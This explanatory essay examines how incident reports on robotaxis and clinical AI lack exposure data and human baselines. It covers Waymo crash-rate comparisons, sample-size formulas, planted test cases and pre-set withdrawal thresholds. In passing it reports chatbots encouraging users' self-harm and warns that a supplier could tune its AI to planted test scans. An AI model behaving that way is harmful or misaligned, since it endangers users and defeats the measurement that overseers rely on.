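The order collects injury severity and the software version, although a company can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies need not report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so outsiders have to estimate the distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* did so by interpolating between totals that Waymo had announced, such as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. This method cannot be used for a company that does not announce its mileage.

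When crash counts aren't adjusted for miles driven, growth in automated driving can look like growing danger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts 828 crashes in the federal files from 2021 to 2024 and another 1,622 from then until August 2026, almost double the number in less than half the time. But Waymo, the largest operator, drove about 50 million driverless miles in the first period and about 220 million more by June 2026. That suggests a falling crash rate but can't establish one, because the files include other companies and NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025.

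The crash reports also leave out near misses, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. A robotaxi that drives into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything does not meet that definition, so the fault behind California's order against Waymo could recur many times without producing a crash report. NHTSA can still learn of such incidents in other ways, as it did from Waymo's recalls.

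American medical-device reports are older and broader. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths too. The FDA publishes the reports but warns against calculating rates from them, because it doesn't know how many events go unreported or how often people use each device. The scheme is also poorly suited to AI errors in reading medical images. A missed tumour may not look like a malfunction if the software was expected to miss some, and when a radiologist misses one without software, there is no device to report.

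ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has run a voluntary and confidential reporting network for device problems since 1972. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ECRI extended the network in August 2026 to errors and near misses involving clinical AI. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the sender, so the network may well be good at finding hazards. But it can't produce error rates, as ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly hospital quality and safety leaders, shows. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents, and nobody counted how many AI outputs the respondents had seen. If a third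 of the people responsible for safety can't tell whether they encountered an error, the errors they report will be a small and unrepresentative sample.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone may have died as a result. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and welfare decisions, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. The reporting duty will therefore have little effect before then. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 also leaves most injuries from medical devices to the EU's separate device rules.

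Mengesha and colleagues note that each report under the Act leads to an individual investigation, and that no authority has to combine or publish the reports. Article 72 is more promising for comparisons because it requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use. It doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could comply without measuring a human baseline. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few large developers and the most serious incidents.

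The AI Incident Database gathers news reports about harm from AI. Mengesha and colleagues treat such databases as a lower limit on harm, and warn that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, though three of the 12 were reports of safety tests in which no user came to harm. One entry can represent a single death or thousands of conversations. They estimate that the two entries represented two harms, and that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither figure is an error rate, because the database doesn't count the conversations that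 went well.

| Scheme | Exposure | Severity | Software version | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | No | Yes, on its own scale rather than the one police use | Yes, but the company can ask to keep it confidential | No |
| FDA device reports | No | Yes (death, serious injury or malfunction) | Sometimes, as part of the device's identifier | No |
| ECRI's network | No | Includes whether the error reached a patient | Not specified in the announcement | No |
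| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not required | Covers serious incidents only | Not specified in the article | No |
| AI Incident Database | No | As the news reports describe it | Rarely | No |

### How researchers build a human benchmark for robotaxis

Researchers have had to add the missing columns themselves. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this for the insurers' institute's study of Waymo. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and worked through them in three steps:

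1. They merged repeated reports of the same crash, which left 977.
2. They removed incidents that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. They also dropped two with no usable account, which left 736.
3. They kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, which left 159.

The human crash data came from police reports for the same urban areas and years. Freeway crashes, which made up 22% of the human total, were excluded along with freeway miles because Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate on freeways. This left about 222 billion miles and 900,000 crashes.

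The third step reverses the result. Before it, the count for Waymo's driverless cars is 372 crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, which looks more than 80% worse than human drivers' 4.1 police-reported crashes per million. After it, the count for the same cars and miles is 64 crashes, or 1.3 per million, which is 68% better than the human rate. This is a close real counterpart to the detection gap in the imaginary screening programme.

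The human figures undercount crashes because about half of American crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues corrected for this by excluding automated-car crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo's own researchers have used another method, adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. Either method can be fair, but using both would correct for the same thing twice. Doubling the human rate to about 8 per million while keeping Waymo's filtered rate of 1.3 would change Waymo's apparent reduction in crashes from 68% to 84%.

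A third method is to count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those with a serious injury or an airbag deployment. This needs the least guesswork but leaves far fewer crashes to count. Whichever method they choose, researchers also have to compare driving on similar roads. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched vehicle types, road types and locations before comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

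### What remains in dispute

Applying the reasonable-person test takes judgment. Teoh and colleagues had three people read the accounts, accepted a decision if two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. If they had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they were sure about, the reduction would have been 88%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to apply a similar test, and the model judged 27% of crashes reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would cut the reduction to about 61%. These judgments change the size of Waymo's advantage a good deal but don't come close to removing it.

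Police reporting of crashes varies by place. Arizona required a report for damage above $300 during the study, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the human rate in Phoenix and makes Waymo look better there. Waymo (2025) says that police data in California systematically under-record crashes that only damage property, and the company stopped showing police-reported comparisons on its safety website partly for that reason. Under-recording lowers the human rate and makes Waymo look worse. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain why Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was only 35%, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage was 71% in Los Angeles, which has the same state rules.

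Estimates of human mileage are uncertain as well. The official figure for the San Francisco area rose by 29% in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage. A higher mileage estimate lowers the calculated human crash rate. With the previous year's mileage, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco for 2024 would have been about 46% instead of 31%.

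Crash severity is hard to compare because similar records can mean different things for robotaxis and human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight, so counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash makes robotaxis look worse. Empty cars make robotaxis look better, because there may be no one inside to hurt. In the more serious driverless crashes, someone was hurt 14% of the time when the robotaxi was empty and 44% when it had passengers, compared with 66% for human drivers' crashes. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference between robotaxis and human drivers.

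The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found Waymo's below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it. The paper's crash rate for Uber drivers was lower than the university estimates behind Cruise's claim to be safer than ride-hail drivers, so a robotaxi could look better or worse depending on which ride-hail figures a regulator used. Robotaxi companies also report minor contacts that Uber drivers may not, which could exaggerate Cruise's rate, but Waymo was subject to the same reporting rules and still had a lower crash rate than the human drivers.

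### A report that allows a fair comparison

An incident report needs a few more lines to put an error in proportion. In the screening programme, the report on one missed tumour might read as follows, if the programme had measured the AI and its staff on 39,000 scans each:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | Cancer diagnosed 11 months after an all-clear, and visible when reviewers looked at the image again |
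| Conditions | Old scanner, current software version |
| Exposure | 39,000 scans read by the AI and 39,000 by people |
| Miss rate per 10,000 scans | AI 12 (95% interval 9 to 16), people 20 (16 to 25) |
| Miss rate on the old scanner | AI 87 (51 to 140), people 21 (6 to 53) |
| Response | People read the old scanner's images while the developer investigates |

A journalist who saw only the first row could reasonably call for the AI's removal. The fourth row is evidence against that, and the fifth supports giving the old scanner's images back to people, one of the responses short of full withdrawal. Overall, the interval for the difference between the AI and people runs from about 2 to 14 fewer misses per 10,000 scans with the AI. This is a better guide than their separate intervals, which almost touch and so might make the difference seem doubtful.

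The first row is a fair comparison only if the same definition of an error applies to the AI and the human process. "A cancer diagnosed within two years of an all-clear, and visible on the original image" could apply to both. "A software malfunction" could apply only to the AI, and "a complaint against a doctor" only to the human process. The definition should also cover harm from needless biopsies, or an AI could look better by flagging more patients.

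Serious crashes are so rare that a robotaxi company may need years to show a change in its rate, but near misses such as entries into closed lanes are common enough to measure in months. They are useful evidence if somebody also counts the human drivers who do the same, for instance with cameras at a sample of closures. Washington's rail-safety commission already does something similar by counting red-signal violations whether a person or the automatic system is driving.

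### Measuring the human baseline

One way to measure human error is blind double review. Two reviewers separately examine a random sample of finished cases without knowing whether a person or the AI decided them, or what happened to the patient, and a third settles disagreements. The overlap between the first two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of what both overlooked. If one finds 30 missed tumours and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, the estimated total is 40 (30 × 24 ÷ 18). Together they have found 36, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some tumours are hard for everyone to see, and no reviewer can find a tumour that left no sign on the image.

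Planted test cases need far fewer readings. The programme slips scans with known tumours into the ordinary workload and counts how many each reader catches. With 60 tumours in every 10,000 scans, the AI catches 80% of the tumours and people catch 67%. By the formula given below, about 170 planted tumours for each side are enough to distinguish these rates. However, whoever chooses the scans may pick easier or harder tumours than usual, and readers may recognise a test. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the planted cases must stay rare too. Measuring false alarms requires a separate check on healthy scans.

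During parallel running, people and the AI read the same scans independently. The difference between their miss rates depends only on the scans they disagree about, because a tumour that both miss adds equally to both totals. Suppose that in every 10,000 scans, both miss 8 tumours, people miss another 12 that the AI catches, and the AI misses another 4 that people catch. About 20,000 scans would be enough to show the difference, and reviewers would need to check at most about 1,600 disagreements, nearly all of them false alarms. Patients also benefit, because a tumour that either reader catches gets treated, although more healthy people face further tests.

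A programme should measure how often its staff miss cancers before the AI takes over. It is harder afterwards, because staff lose practice and the programme has to give them scans to read without help. Randomly assigning 39,000 scans to human readers would lead to about 31 more missed cancers than letting the AI read them. This would harm identifiable patients, and an ethics committee might refuse it. Planted cases avoid most of the problem, since the programme already knows which patients have cancer.

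### How many cases it takes

To compare two error rates in separate groups, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, which means that a study would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists. For 12 and 20 misses per 10,000, the calculation goes:

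- (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.
- The bracket is 0.0012 × 0.9988 + 0.0020 × 0.9980, or about 0.0032.
- The squared difference is 0.0008², or 0.00000064.
- So n is about 39,000 scans in each group.

The imaginary programme reads that many scans, counting both groups, in about four weeks, though it may have to wait two years for the missed cancers to appear. A clinic that reads ten scans a day would need 21 years, so small institutions have to pool their results or use planted cases. Even a study of this size has a one in five chance of missing the difference.

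The required sample size depends mostly on the gap between the two error rates. Telling 18 misses per 10,000 from 20 would take about 740,000 scans in each group, so an institution is unlikely to learn whether a slightly better AI is in fact better, though choosing wrongly would also do little harm. On the old scanner, where the AI misses 88 per 10,000 and people miss 20, about 1,800 scans in each group are enough. A sample of 39,000 would contain about 1,950 old-scanner scans, so one study is just large enough for both questions. It would be too small for a group that makes up 1% of scans, unless the programme deliberately collected more scans from that group.

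### Thresholds fixed in advance

If an institution sets its limits after a bad headline, the headline will influence them. The programme could instead decide before launch to plant 200 known tumours a month, of which the AI should catch about 160 and the staff about 133.

- **Investigate** if the AI catches fewer than 148. An unchanged AI would do this by chance about one month in sixty.
- **Withdraw** if it catches 133 or fewer, the level of the people who would take over.
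- **Return** when a repaired version catches at least 148 of a fresh set, including tumours like the ones it missed.

If the AI became as bad as the staff, it would cross the investigation line almost every month and the withdrawal line about every other month, so the programme would find out quickly. The programme should remeasure the staff's score each year because the withdrawal line depends on it.

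The rule for switching the system back on may matter most, though it gets the least attention. If the programme required a score of 190 out of 200, a system much better than the staff could stay off permanently. The rule should also name the person who must order the test and give a date.

Under these rules, an institution reviews the case after a single publicised miss, but uses the AI's score on planted cases to decide whether to keep it. The exceptions are failures that reveal something planted cases can't measure, such as a defect that a recent update introduced into every copy or an operator who hid results. Robotaxis need different measures, since nobody can plant crashes on a public road. A regulator could set limits on frequent events, such as airbag crashes per million miles, and leave deaths to a slower review.

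### Objections

Incident reporting is cheap. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that companies will file 9,574 reports a year on automated cars and driver-assistance systems, at two hours each, for about $2.4 million in labour, or about $250 a report. Adding the miles that a fleet already logs would cost little more. Measuring human error is more expensive. Reading 39,000 scans a second time would occupy about eight radiologists for a year, at 5,000 scans each. That expense is reasonable for a large programme, since a mistaken one-year withdrawal of the AI would lead to 800 missed tumours, and a small programme can plant test cases instead. Regulators may still decline to change their rules. NHTSA received 14 public comments, most of them supportive but proposing changes, and decided in 2026 to keep its order as it was. The insurers' institute published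 its case for mandatory mileage reports about two months later.

Staff may reasonably object that measuring a human baseline is surveillance. ECRI (2026) lists a culture of blame and the failure to recognise and report harm among the year's main patient-safety concerns. TechTarget (2026) cites ECRI's view that staff under-report when reporting is complicated or when they don't feel safe. If managers used planted cases to discipline individuals, people would learn to spot the tests and would report less, which would widen the detection gap. The comparison needs only the group's error rate, so an outside body can hold the individual results and release only that rate. In a department of three radiologists, a group rate does little to hide individual results, which is another reason to pool data across hospitals.

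A supplier could skew the comparison by tuning its software to the planted scans, and staff could skew it by taking unusual care during a measurement period. Even innocent differences in how companies fill in a form can distort a result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only "none" as driverless would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Written definitions, new test cases each month and an outside body to choose them would prevent the easiest tricks. Software that reads the reports needs checking too. When the same study changed irrelevant details in crash accounts, its language model's judgment changed 18% of the time.

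Operators also control most of the evidence. Nearly all the crash accounts that Teoh and colleagues read were at least partly blacked out, some of them completely. The accounts can also favour the company that wrote them. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore used the contact data to determine who struck whom. Regulators can likewise ask for more fixed fields and less narrative, and check what operators submit against police reports and insurance claims. NHTSA can also seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports. None of this would catch an operator who hid an event that was recorded nowhere else, so screening programmes should link their records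 to cancer registries that the supplier doesn't run.

The most serious objection to a human baseline is that a company could use a good average to put off repairing defects it could have fixed. Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating those rates does not by itself make a deployment safe. Agencies should therefore separate the decision to withdraw a system from the decision to demand a repair. They need the human rate to decide on withdrawal, because that depends on who would take over. The human rate has no bearing on whether to demand a repair, which depends on whether the developer can reasonably remove the danger. Waymo filed recalls for its closed-lane fault while its cars were having far fewer serious crashes on city streets than human drivers. An agency with one well-known number will be tempted to use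 it for both decisions, but publishing a list of known, unrepaired faults beside the error rate, with a deadline for each, would make that harder.
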